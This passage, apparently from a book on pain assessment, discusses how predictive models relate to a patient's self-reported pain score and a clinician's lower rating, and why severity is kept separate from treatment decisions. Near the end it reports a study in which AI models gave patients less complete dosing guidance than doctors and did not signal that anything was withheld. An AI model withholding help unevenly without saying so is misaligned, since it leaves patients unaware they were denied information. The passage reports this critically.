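| Pain of 6 now, and 9 was the worst moment today | 3 too high | 1 too low | 1 too high | Correct if she explains |
| Pain of 5, and she is overstating it | 4 too high | Correct | 2 too high | Probably still 4 too high |

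The predictions in the first column assume that the model is given her rating of 9. If the clinician's note leaves it out, a model trained on patients' reports has to estimate it from the rest of the note. As with the Ash users, such estimates lean toward the average. If patients on the ward report 6 on average and the notes are as informative as those users' conversations, the average prediction for patients who report 9 would be about 7.4. The prediction for her could be even lower if the note describes her as comfortable. Training on patients' reports therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's estimate will match a particular patient's report.

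A model that predicts the clinician's number is useful for filling in a missing clinician rating or finding a clinician who scores differently from colleagues. It is misleading as a second opinion on the woman's pain, because it learned to give a 5 from clinicians who may also mistake stillness for comfort. A doctor who sees two 5s and one 9 may then wrongly discount her 9.

Another model could show both numbers and the gap between them, which could prompt someone to return to her bedside. Some gap is normal when pain is severe, so the model should compare her gap with those of other patients who report 9. If the model has to estimate both numbers from a note, it may miss an unusual gap because its estimates will tend toward typical values. Staff could also misuse the gap by averaging the two numbers, or by treating a large gap as proof that she exaggerates, in which case the model would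 have added a new kind of doubting language to her record.

A model that asks her questions can learn things that neither number shows. It could ask whether the 9 describes her pain now or at its worst, what happens when she moves or coughs, and how the pain compares with yesterday's. Her answers could explain both the 9 and her stillness. This is the best of the four designs when she can answer, because it gathers new evidence instead of guessing from old evidence.

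Asking her more questions can still go wrong, because she may be too drowsy or tired to answer, or may repeat an overstatement. Questions such as "But you look comfortable, so is it really a 9?" could also pressure her into giving a lower number, which would then look like a correction. The model should ask open questions and keep her original answer alongside any revised one.

### When the model only repeats the number

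If a model already has the patient's number, copying it is the best way to predict that number. In symbols, if $s$ is the self-report and $x$ is everything else in the record, then

$$E[s \mid s, x] = s$$

If the record already states the score, the rest of the record cannot improve the prediction. A model that reads "9 out of 10" and returns 9 has shown only that it can find the number. Some models did this in Young and Matthews' pain experiment.

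Finding a recorded pain rating can still be useful. A model could collect ratings from thousands of old notes, or make sure that a summary keeps the patient's 9 when the clinician has recorded a 5. But to add information about the patient, it has to predict or find something the rating doesn't contain. It could estimate whether she will report severe pain tomorrow, or detect that her pain has risen from yesterday's 4, which might point to a complication. A model can also estimate a missing self-report, as Pierson and colleagues' network did from knee X-rays, but staff should replace the estimate once the patient answers.

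### Believing a report and granting a request

The clinician can accept the woman's rating of 9 without having to give her the drug she asks for. If an opioid has already slowed her breathing, another dose could be dangerous, so the clinician can withhold it and try a different kind of pain relief. A clinician who is unsure about the rating can still treat her pain and see whether she improves.

Some respondents to the consultation on the definition of pain wanted its notes to include treatment as well as respect. They complained that the draft omitted an older statement about the need for "appropriate pain-relieving treatment". The word "appropriate" leaves room for clinical judgment but does not justify changing the patient's score.

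A clinician who lowers a pain score to justify a treatment decision can mislead the next doctor. A doctor who reads "pain 5, no further opioid" may conclude that the patient is fairly comfortable, whereas "reports pain of 9, opioid withheld because of slow breathing" makes clear that she still needs help. A model that scores pain should therefore keep severity separate from its treatment recommendation. Otherwise, training it to be cautious about opioids could also teach it to give lower pain scores.

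Patients who are refused help cannot always tell whether it was because someone disbelieved them. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses a test in which five models received the same 22 clinical cases, worded as questions from either a patient or a doctor. The models gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug's dose, while a patient with the same problem received only a general referral.

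The paper treats this difference as a form of epistemic injustice. But it doesn't show that the models gave patients' accounts less credibility, because developers may have trained the models to withhold dosing instructions from people without medical supervision. Nothing in the replies indicated that information was missing or why, so patients couldn't tell whether to give more evidence or look for help elsewhere.
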